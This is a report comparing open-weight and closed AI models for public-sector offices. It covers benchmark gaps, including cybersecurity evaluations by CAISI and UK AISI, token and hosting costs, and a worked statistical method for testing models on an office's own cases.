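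CAISI's results are hard to compare with other testers' for similar reasons. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than others', and it averages ARC-AGI-2 results differently from the benchmark's makers. The 17-benchmark analysis expresses reluctance to mix CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores with the official ones. The safest comparisons are between models in the same CAISI table.

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, because CAISI keeps the tasks private so that they don't leak into training data. CAISI has promised a detailed description, but until it appears, outsiders can't judge whether rewriting command-line programs is a fair test of programming in general.

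I don't expect any of these objections to reduce the estimated gap from eight months to two for programming or security work, where V4-Pro trails by wide margins on several tests. On exam-style science or mathematics questions, DeepSeek's own figure is closer to what CAISI measured.

### Programming and cybersecurity

V4-Pro's uneven results are typical of open models. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, against GPT-5's 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, Kimi scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%.

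GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, had a similar profile. Zhipu placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, it equalled Opus 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond and school mathematics, but scored 42% on PortBench against 61% for Opus 4.8. The difference between its PortBench score and V4-Pro's 44% was within the margins of error. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity, it was level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

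For security work, these comparisons may overstate the difference a customer would notice. CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, which block certain requests, to measure the most the models could do. The versions on sale have those safeguards on. The safeguards should matter little for sorting letters or summarising files.

In its own tests, UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, and that V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security training, and the hardest need an expert with ten years' experience. In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

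The gap was wider on long tasks. UK AISI also tested the models on simulated attacks on company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for security work. The institute considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a security skill or because it lost track of a long task. If the second explanation is right, the result matters to any office that wants a model to handle a case through many steps on its own.

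Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought a large jump in cybersecurity skills in April 2026. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far below the leading closed models. The institutes ran only a few tests, partly because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

Governments have since assessed GLM-5.3. CAISI published an assessment of its security skills on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Zhipu's competitor Anthropic. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October, finding that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing code that exploits software flaws, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) on the Japanese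 news site 日本時事新聞.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. Epoch AI measured this lag in October, whereas UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months measures lags at release. When GLM-5.3 came out in August, it was only about four months behind, since its score of 160 on Epoch AI's security index lies between those of GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April. By October, the best closed models scored 171.

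GLM-5.3 may have come closer to proprietary models in programming. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* cites FrontierSWE, an independent ranking based on difficult software projects, which placed the model second, behind Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 was fifth. The ranking covers each model together with the software that runs it, and GLM-5.3 used Anthropic's Claude Code. An office that runs GLM-5.3 with different software could get different results.

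### Images, long tasks and long documents

Epoch AI tests visual reasoning with 60 photographs of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. Open models are about seven months behind on this test. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so if the pace was steady, a seven-month lag would mean a gap of about 36 points. But the photographs show only three pieces of furniture, and the test is a poor guide to how well a model reads scanned forms.

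Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months on long tasks. It uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. For closed models, this length has doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would manage about seven.

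Mozilla concludes that both open-weight and proprietary models are adequate for tasks under eight hours. That is too generous, because METR reports the task length at which a model fails half the time, and few offices could accept that failure rate. Mozilla also describes its calculation as a simplified version of METR's method. UK AISI's simulated attacks, which test long tasks directly but in only one field, suggest that open-weight models lag further behind.

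One of the largest differences is in how the models handle long documents. In a test that hides several facts in a text of a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and V4-Pro found 41%. Most of the results in Mozilla's comparison come from the companies that sell the models, so readers should treat this one with the same caution as any developer's score. It is also weak evidence of how well the models handle a 50-page case file, which is far shorter. A body that wants to search whole archives in one request should give it more weight.

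### Office work and guessing

Open models have led on some tasks. Kimi K3 immediately took first place in a ranking of website code in which developers vote without knowing which model wrote the code. Closed models are ahead in professional knowledge work, where Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 points on the GDPval-AA benchmark. If these points follow the usual Elo formula, which is used to rate chess players, graders would prefer Fable 5's work to Kimi K3's in about 63 of 100 comparisons.

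Epoch AI's tests on its own work come closer to what an office does. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, such as drafting a short research report or building a data tool, with about as much background as a new employee would get. Hong and colleagues report that the two leading models, both closed, scored 65% on average. According to Mantell and Stewart, closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as data analysis, while open models struggled even with those. Epoch AI tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it sets for employees. Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, but the results suggest that open models' good performance on public benchmarks doesn't carry over fully to work that nobody designed as a test.

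Accuracy scores also don't show how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining to answer. CAISI's science tables give only the share of correct answers, so the two count the same. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions about benefit rules correctly. On the other 20, the first guesses wrongly 18 times and declines to answer twice, while the second guesses wrongly four times and declines 16 times. Their accuracy is identical, but the first model's guessing rate on those 20 questions is 90% and the second's is 20%. A caseworker can look up the 16 answers the second model didn't give, but can't tell from the first model's responses which 18 are wrong.

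This could matter more for open models if they have less factual knowledge, as DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged of V3.2, because they would more often have to either guess or answer "I don't know". But a model with little knowledge may still rarely guess, so an office can't infer its guessing rate from its accuracy or openness. The office has to count wrong answers and "I don't know" responses separately for each model it considers.

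## Working out what the same accuracy costs

Two equally accurate models can cost very different amounts to use, and their price lists don't show which is cheaper. The bill depends on the price per token, the number of tokens a model uses for each task, how much of the input it has processed before, and how often it fails. For an office that runs a model on its own server, the cost per task depends mainly on how busy the server is.

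### Why DeepSeek's models are cheap to run

DeepSeek's recent models need little calculation per token. V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters for each token it writes (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*), and V4.1-Flash activates only a third as many. V4.1-Flash needs about half as much calculation to read a token as to write one, because most of the input passes through only the first 20 of its 40 layers. This suits office work, where a request often involves a long document and a short answer.

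The models also need little memory for the text they are working on. As a language model reads, it stores some numbers for each token to refer back to, in what is called the KV cache (for "keys and values"). The cache takes up space on the same chips as the model, so the smaller it is, the more requests a chip can handle at once. DeepSeek has compressed it in several ways, such as letting many layers share one cache and storing each number in four bits. DeepSeek's technical report on V4.1-Flash gives a size of 890 bytes per token, a 437th of what the company's first model needed. For a case file of 50,000 tokens, that is about 45 megabytes instead of 19 gigabytes (GB). V4's cache was already small, at about 2% of the size of a common design's for a million tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

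A small cache also costs little to store. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, DeepSeek's service loads the numbers it stored for that text and charges much less for that part of the input. It keeps these numbers on its disks for at least 72 hours. The saving stops at the first token that differs, so an office that checks letters against a rulebook should put the rulebook first and the letter last. An office that sends confidential files should also note that the stored numbers are a processed form of those files.

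Caching can greatly reduce the bill when software agents do the work, because an agent resends its whole history at every step. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a biology project whose agents used 75.1 billion DeepSeek tokens, of which only 1.41 billion were uncached. The tokens cost $3,339 at list prices, or about 4.4 cents per million. They would have cost about $50,000 at the 66 cents per million that DeepSeek charged in September for uncached V4-Pro input outside peak hours. Offices that send the model a different letter each time will save much less. In early 2025, 56.3% of the input to DeepSeek's service came from the cache, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025).

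Software also makes a large difference. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement in V4-Pro's serving performance within 26 days. This is an extreme case, but it is a good reason to keep a server's software up to date. In October, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its own models. Brand and Lambert think DeepInfer is probably far more efficient for these models than the usual free programs, and cite estimates that DeepSeek keeps up to 90% of its token revenue after running costs. They expect other hosts to adopt it, which would lower prices or raise the hosts' profits.

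### What the $5.6 million training figure covers

DeepSeek is also known for a low training cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Almost all of those hours went into the main training run. The figure excludes salaries and, as the report states, earlier research and trial runs.

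Trial runs can use a lot of computing time. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers of another open model tested four settings for one stage of training, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Choosing one setting took about 37,000 chip-hours in total.

Users are not billed directly for any of this. Anyone can download V3 for free but then has to pay to run it. In early 2025, running V3 and R1 for all its customers cost DeepSeek $87,072 a day, again at $2 per chip-hour, so the running costs overtook the training figure after 64 days. In the same statistics, an eight-chip server could read about 73,700 tokens a second, including cached ones, or write about 14,800, which helps explain why written tokens cost more than read ones.

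### From price per token to cost per solved task

In its evaluation of V4-Pro, CAISI also compared the model's cost with that of an American model. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4-Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's on one benchmark to 41% more on another, although neither model's price per token changed between benchmarks.

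Some of this variation comes from the mix of tokens. V4-Pro's price for input was more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's, but its output was cheaper, and so was its cached input. Suppose an office sends a request with 10,000 tokens of rules and correspondence and gets back 2,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning. With nothing cached, V4-Pro costs

10,000 × $1.74/1,000,000 + 2,000 × $3.48/1,000,000 = $0.0174 + $0.0070 = $0.0244

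or about 2.4 cents. The table compares this with GPT-5.4 mini, and with a request whose first 9,000 tokens are in the cache.

| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output, per million tokens | $3.48 | $4.50 |
| Request with nothing cached | 2.4 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Request with 90% of the input cached | 0.9 cents | 1.0 cents |

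The two models cost the same when about three quarters of the input is cached. This assumes that both write 2,000 tokens, but models differ in how much they write. If V4-Pro needed 4,000 tokens for the same answer, the cached request would cost 1.6 cents, and GPT-5.4 mini would again be cheaper.

The user can control some of this. vLLM's guide to V4.1-Flash says that reasoning can be set from 1 to 100, and that settings of 60 to 80 keep most of the accuracy of 100 with less than half the tokens. "High" means 75 on DeepSeek's service but 50 in the downloadable version, so if an office moves from the service to its own server, the same request will cost less but may get a worse answer. Token use also varies by model. Brand and Lambert found Reflection's Beam second only to GPT-6 Astra in how few tokens it needed for its results.

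Failed attempts cost money as well. If a model costs c per attempt and solves a share p of the tasks, then

cost per solved task = c / p

A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and solves half the tasks costs 2 cents per solved task. One that costs 1.5 cents per attempt and solves 90% costs about 1.7 cents per solved task, so it is cheaper overall. CAISI's comparison leaves out this effect because it counts only tasks that both models solved. That makes little difference when the models are about equally accurate, as they mostly were here, but it would matter a lot in comparing V4-Pro with GPT-5.5 on hard programming work.

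The formula also assumes that checking which attempts succeeded costs nothing. A programmer can run an automatic test, but a person usually has to find and correct a misread letter. If each correction takes a caseworker five minutes at $36 an hour, it costs $3. A model that is one percentage point less accurate would therefore cost an extra 3 cents per letter on average, more than the whole price of either request in the table. When staff must correct errors, a small difference in accuracy can outweigh the difference in token prices.

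### Prices in autumn 2026

CAISI's prices date from spring, and OpenAI and DeepSeek have both changed theirs since. In July, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions the pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in an open model's list price.

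The table gives standard prices per million tokens and the cost of the same request, with nothing cached. OpenAI's prices are from its *Flagship models* and its help pages, and DeepSeek's are from its *Models & Pricing* as it stood on 8 September, just before V4.1-Flash came out. The price of Claude Fable 5.1 is from CloudZero, which sells cost-management software.

| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Cost of the request |
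|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | 20 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | 16 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | 4 cents |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2.00 | $10.00 | 4 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Closed | $1.00 | $5.00 | 2 cents |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | Open | $0.66 | $1.98 | 1.1 cents |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | Open | $0.22 | $0.66 | 0.35 cents |
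| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.2 cents |

The most accurate open model costs as much per token as OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol, and the cheapest model in the table is closed. Mozilla's report put the best open model two index points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. That comparison is useful for the most expensive closed models, but it doesn't cover the cheap ones, and it uses prices per token. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that Mozilla campaigns for open models. The table doesn't show accuracy, so an office should first find out which of these models are good enough for its job and then compare their costs.

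DeepSeek doubles its prices on weekdays from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC. In winter, the second period runs from 07:00 to 11:00 in Berlin, while an office in Washington would pay the lower price throughout its working day. Closed developers also offer discounts for slower service. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests that can wait two hours and 40% off those that can wait eight, and has a half-price tier for many models.

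OpenAI adds 10% to the bill for processing data in a chosen region, and another 10% for the service it runs for FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. It also charges for storing text in a cache for reuse. With GPT-6.2 Astra, storing a million tokens for 30 minutes costs $10 instead of the usual $8 for reading them, and each later use costs 40 cents, so the office saves money the first time it reuses the text. Storing the same text for 12 hours costs $20, so the office must reuse it twice to save money.

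### How much memory a self-hosted model needs

An office that wants to run a model itself needs enough memory to hold all the parameters. A first estimate is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

V4.1-Flash's 552 billion parameters take up 276 GB at four bits each. Storing parameters in fewer bits than the developer used, known as quantisation, saves memory but can reduce accuracy. DeepSeek released most of V4.1-Flash's parameters in four bits, so the office doesn't have to compress them further.

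The estimate works well for the V4 models but badly for V4.1-Flash.

| Model | Parameters | Estimate at 4 bits | Actual download |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 142 GB | 160 GB |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 865 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB | 511 GB |

Most of the difference for V4.1-Flash comes from its separate memory component, which the estimate leaves out and which takes eight bits per parameter. The scaling factors needed to turn the four-bit numbers back into usable values add about 24 GB. The download size is therefore a safer starting point than the parameter count. vLLM's guide adds 20% to the download size for working space, which makes 614 GB.

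A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB and can hold V4.1-Flash easily. Four chips are enough if the memory component goes into the server's ordinary memory. This leaves room on the chips for a cache of about 20 million tokens, or 400 case files of 50,000 tokens at once. V4-Pro would just fit on eight chips. Kimi K3 needs a second server or newer chips, such as AMD's MI355X, because its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 GB even at four bits. Eight MI355X chips have about 2,300 GB.

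The same model can also take up more memory on older chips. According to the cloud company Lambda, the four-bit version of V4-Flash requires Nvidia's B200 chips, so an office with the older H100 has to use an eight-bit version, which is 284 GB.

### What a million tokens costs on a rented server

A server costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle. The cost per million tokens is therefore

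cost per million tokens = hourly cost / (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the server's capacity that does useful work. Take a server that costs $25 an hour and can process 18 million tokens an hour. At full use, a million tokens cost 25/18 = $1.39. At 10% utilisation, the server processes only 1.8 million tokens an hour, and a million cost $13.89.

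Few offices come close to using a server fully. Even a server that is busy for all 40 hours of a working week is idle for the other 128, so its utilisation is 24% and its tokens cost $5.83 per million. Running non-urgent work at night or sharing the server with other agencies raises utilisation.

Real servers in 2026 are often faster than the one in this example, and many are more expensive. Lambda ran V4-Flash on an eight-chip server with 32 requests at a time and measured about 11,000 to 13,200 tokens a second, counting both those read and those written. The middle of that range is about 43 million tokens an hour. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, gives median rents in August of $3.38 an hour for an H100, $4.47 for an H200 and $6.22 for a B200. Eight chips therefore cost between $27 and $50 an hour, depending on the type. At those rents, V4-Flash costs between 63 cents and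 $1.15 per million tokens if the server is fully used.

DeepSeek's own service would have been cheaper than a rented server running at the speed Lambda measured, even if the server was never idle. The request with 10,000 input and 2,000 output tokens cost 0.35 cents off-peak, which is 29 cents per million tokens. At peak times, the price was 59 cents per million tokens.

Large operators can achieve lower costs for two reasons. They pay less for chips: SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates in *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* that owning a B200 chip costs a very large cloud company $1.73 an hour, less than a third of the median rent. They also have enough customers for each chip to process many requests at once, which produces more tokens in total but delivers them to each customer more slowly. SemiAnalysis measured this trade-off for V4-Pro, and the last column below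 adjusts its results to the median rent.

| Speed for each user, tokens per second | Cost per million tokens, large owner | Cost per million tokens, renter |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $0.07 | $0.25 |
| 116 | $0.29 | $1.04 |
| 171 | $0.79 | $2.84 |

At 60 tokens a second, a 750-word letter takes about 17 seconds to write, which is fast enough for most office work. A body that insists on the highest speed pays 11 times as much. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. Another SemiAnalysis page, *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, gives 30 cents at only 50 tokens a second.

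Agent work is much cheaper because most of its input is cached. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts V4.1-Flash at $0.004 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 chips and V4-Pro at $0.011, again for a large owner. Kimi K3 is more expensive. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* repeats a SemiAnalysis figure of $0.15 for it on a similar workload. Part of the difference arises because the K3 figure is for a higher speed per user.

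Rents vary widely between suppliers. Spheron, another cloud company, charged $22.04 an hour for four H200s on 12 November, or about $193,000 for a year. Four is the smallest number of H200s listed for V4.1-Flash in vLLM's guide. IntuitionLabs found on-demand prices of $6.88 to $14.24 per chip-hour at the largest cloud companies in September, so eight chips there could cost more than $100 an hour. Rents for the newest chips have also risen. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) shows the median rising from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the chips and suppliers in the group change from month to month.

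### Adding staff, power and a spare server

Buying protects an office from rising rents. IntuitionLabs quotes estimates of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight H200s and $400,000 to $500,000 for one with eight B200s. At the median August rent, renting an H200 server continuously for 14 months would cost as much as buying one for $370,000. Renting one for only 50 hours a week would cost about $93,000 a year, the same as that purchase price spread over four years. But the office would have to load the model again each time, and might not find a server available when it needed one.

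The server is only part of the cost. The budget below is for an office that buys two servers, so that one can take over if the other fails. The assumptions about power, pay and the servers' working life are illustrative, and each office should replace them with its own.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two H200 servers | $370,000 each, used for four years | $185,000 |
| Electricity and cooling | 10 kilowatts per server, 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | $26,000 |
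| Staff | Two engineers at $150,000 each, including overheads | $300,000 |
| Total | | $511,000 |

Staff account for more than half of the total. A ministry that already employs people to run similar machines would pay less, but one engineer is hardly enough for a service that has to keep running when staff are ill or on holiday.

The cost per request depends almost entirely on volume. With 250 working days a year and the same request of 12,000 tokens, it comes to:

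| Requests per working day | Cost per request, self-hosted |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.04 |
| 10,000 | 20 cents |
| 50,000 | 4.1 cents |

At 1,000 requests a day, self-hosting costs about 13 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most expensive closed models. It becomes cheaper than Astra at about 13,000 requests a day, and costs the same as GPT-6.2 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro's own service at about 51,000. If each server handles 12,000 tokens a second, as in Lambda's test of V4-Flash, 50,000 requests would take the two servers about seven hours.

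On these assumptions, self-hosting never becomes cheaper than GPT-6 Luna. Even if both servers ran at full capacity day and night, a request would cost 0.8 cents, four times Luna's price. An office for which a cheap closed model is accurate enough therefore can't justify self-hosting by cost. It would need another reason, such as a law that keeps its files on its own premises, and could then see from its budget roughly what that protection costs. Cost could justify self-hosting for a large agency that needs a strong model for tens of thousands of requests a day, particularly if much of its input repeats.

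### Models that fit one server or one chip

The most accurate open models are too large for many offices' hardware. In September, Mozilla used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to compare the best open models for each size of machine. The best model for a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. If "the top" means the leading closed model, which was three points ahead of the best open model, these smaller models trailed the best open model by seven and 20 points.

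The gap for a single server has probably shrunk since then, because Mozilla's figures predate V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek reports that before its final training stages, the model matched V4-Pro at the same stage in knowledge, reasoning and programming, with a third of the parameters. It says the finished model is comparable to Kimi K3 in mathematics and competitive programming, but trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. The October version improved from 31.2 to 42.3 on one such test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and writes shorter answers. All of these results are DeepSeek's own.

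An office that can't use Chinese models could consider Reflection's Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. It would take up about 250 GB at four bits, or 501 GB at eight, and fits on one H200 server either way. In October, Brand and Lambert called it the strongest American open model under a permissive licence, though not the most accurate open model overall.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, can run on a single chip. Its four-bit version needs about 60 GB, less than half the memory of an H200. Brand and Lambert consider it strong for its size and say that a powerful laptop can run it. A model like this may be enough for sorting letters, but a 20-point gap makes it a poor first choice for checking benefit claims.

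An office can also run V4.1-Flash on one chip if it accepts lower speeds. Nvidia's desktop DGX Station combines a chip with 252 GB of fast memory and 496 GB of slower memory, and the model spreads across both. vLLM's guide reports about 90 tokens a second for one user, and about 420 in total for 16 simultaneous users, or 26 each. At that total speed, the machine could write at most about 750 of the example's 2,000-token answers an hour, not counting the time to read the documents.

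## Testing a model on a public body's own work

Comparing prices only makes sense among models that are accurate enough for the job, and general benchmarks don't show an office which those are. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 1,300 papers on tests for AI agents, looking for tests that use realistic public-sector tasks, follow a process from one step to the next, and report both cost and fairness, meaning whether the system works equally well for different groups. No test met all the criteria, and 78% reported neither cost nor fairness. A language model did most of the sorting, but it generally judged the tests more leniently than human experts did, so the shortage of suitable tests is probably real.

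Exam questions are also tidier than the requests an office receives. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, most strong models scored higher on judicial exams than on requests for legal advice, which were longer and more varied.

Rankings can change even between two sets of official documents. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on German administrative work for Bundesdruckerei, the German state printing company. Mistral Small 3.1 came first on two of their four sets of documents for summarising, but 27th on Swiss court decisions. When they added their own administrative material to the public question-answering test, 16 of the 39 models moved by at least five places. Some of this movement was chance, since only 23 models' scores changed significantly.

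### Designing the test

The office first writes down what counts as a correct output and how much harm each kind of error does. A benefit letter needs the right amount, legal basis and appeal deadline. A clumsy sentence does little harm, but a wrong deadline could make the claimant lose the right to appeal. In legal search, missing a relevant judgment is usually worse than returning an irrelevant one, because the lawyer can discard an irrelevant judgment but doesn't know about the missing one.

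The office then draws cases at random from recent files, including bad scans and letters in other languages. Staff who pick cases by hand tend to choose clear ones. Rare but important cases may need a separate, larger sample, or the test will contain too few to judge. Unpublished files have another advantage, since they are unlikely to be in the models' training data. The office must either have permission to send the files to the closed model's developer or remove personal details first.

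*Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* is a good example to follow. It compared five locally hosted models with humans on 400 German radiology reports from a Swiss hospital. The researchers used 100 reports to improve the prompts and tested the models on the other 300, so that they didn't tune the prompts to the test cases. Two people extracted the information from each report, and a senior oncologist settled disagreements. The models would pass if their accuracy was no more than five percentage points below the humans'.

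Both models should answer the same cases, but their prompts can differ. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that a translation contest gave all language models the same general instructions, and warns that this might disadvantage systems tuned for other wording. A fairer rule is to spend the same time on each model's prompt.

Experts should mark the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. Even with the names removed, a marker can learn to recognise one model's headings and bullet points, so it helps to convert every answer to plain text. If the task has a single right answer, such as the department that should receive a letter, the expert can write it down before seeing any output.

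The office also sets a minimum accuracy before it sees the results. If it would prefer the open model for other reasons, it also decides in advance how much less accurate than the proprietary model it can be. Otherwise the office could easily decide afterwards that whatever its preferred model scored is good enough.

### A worked example with 500 cases

Suppose an office tests an open and a closed model on the same 500 cases. The open model gets 455 right (91%) and the closed one 470 (94%).

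| | Closed model right | Closed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open model right | 440 | 15 |
| Open model wrong | 30 | 15 |

The 455 cases on which both models were right or both wrong don't affect the difference. It comes from the 30 cases that only the closed model got right (b) and the 15 that only the open model got right (c):

difference = (b − c) / n = (30 − 15) / 500 = 3 percentage points

Another 500 cases would give a slightly different result. The standard error measures this uncertainty:

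standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(45 − 0.45) / 500 ≈ 1.33 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. The closed model is therefore probably better, but its advantage could be tiny or nearly twice what the test measured.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that using the same cases for both models makes the estimate more precise without any extra testing, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If each model had earned its score on a different set of 500 cases, the interval would have run from −0.3 to 6.3 points, and the office couldn't have ruled out that the models were equally good.

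McNemar's test uses only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two models were equally accurate, each of those 45 cases would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would occur about 3.6% of the time. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with a small example.

When a test has few cases, even a large gap between models may be due to chance. In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), two models differed by 14.3 points on one set of German questions, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. In the office's example, with the same proportions, the interval would run from −2.9 to 8.9 points for 100 cases and from 1.7 to 4.3 points for 2,000.

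Whether the open model passes now depends on the limit the office set. The interval reaches 5.6 points, so the model would fail if the office had required confidence that it was no more than five points worse, but would pass with a limit of six.

At 100,000 cases a year, a gap of three percentage points means about 3,000 more errors, with a plausible range of 400 to 5,600. At the prices in the earlier example, 16 cents a request for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4 cents for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the closed model would cost $12,000 a year more. That is worth paying if each avoided error saves more than $4 on average ($12,000/3,000). The break-even saving is $30 if the closed model avoids only 400 errors, and about $2 if it avoids 5,600. Correcting a misread letter cost $3 in the earlier example, so the two models cost about the same overall for errors that staff catch anyway. A wrong benefit decision that leads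 to an appeal costs far more than $4.

Human review can cost more than either model. If a caseworker earning $36 an hour spends two minutes checking each case, checking 100,000 cases costs $120,000 a year, ten times the difference in cost between the two services. A more accurate model would save the most money if it let the office check only some of the cases. If the errors are serious, neither model in this example is accurate enough for that, because even the closed one would make 6,000 errors a year.

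This calculation treats all errors as equal. Suppose 5 of the open model's 45 errors and 10 of the closed model's 30 are serious, and that each serious error costs $200 and each other error $3. The open model's errors then cost $1,120 and the closed model's $2,060, although the open model makes more errors. The experts should therefore record how serious each error is as well as whether the answer is right.

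### Published comparisons in other languages

Dalerci and colleagues found that open and closed models scored nearly the same on German administrative tasks. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine several measures, such as similarity to a reference answer, so a score of 0.78 doesn't mean that 78% of the summaries were right.

| Task | Test items | Best open model | Best closed model | DeepSeek-R1 |
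|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | 3,950 | Mistral Large 3: 0.780 | GPT-4o mini: 0.770 | 0.761 |
| Answering questions about a text | 4,911 | gpt-oss-120b: 0.703 | Mistral Large 2.1: 0.704 | 0.689 |
| Listing a document's topics | 4,404 | Gemma 2 9B: 0.671 | GPT-4o: 0.641 | Not in the top ten |

In question answering, 15 other models were statistically level with the leader. Gemma 2 9B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, came first in the third task, partly because it kept to the short list the prompt asked for. But all three closed models in the comparison date from 2024, while Mistral Large 3 came out in December 2025. The results therefore show that open models match older closed ones for this work, but not that they match Claude Fable 5.2.

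*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of 1,670 questions about Thai law, tested newer models and found a clear gap between proprietary and open ones. Its leaderboard covers 33 models. When the models could search the law in force, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.78, GPT-6.1 Sol 7.28 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the best open model, 6.39. DeepSeek's earlier V4-Flash scored 5.71, so the newer version closed about a third of the gap to Fable 5.1.

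*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and proprietary models depended on the exam. R1 averaged 141.6 marks on the admission test for Indian law schools, ahead of GPT-5 Chat's 134.7. On the Delhi Judicial Service exam, R1 scored 16 marks below the top human candidates, GPT-5 Chat equalled them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them by about 20.

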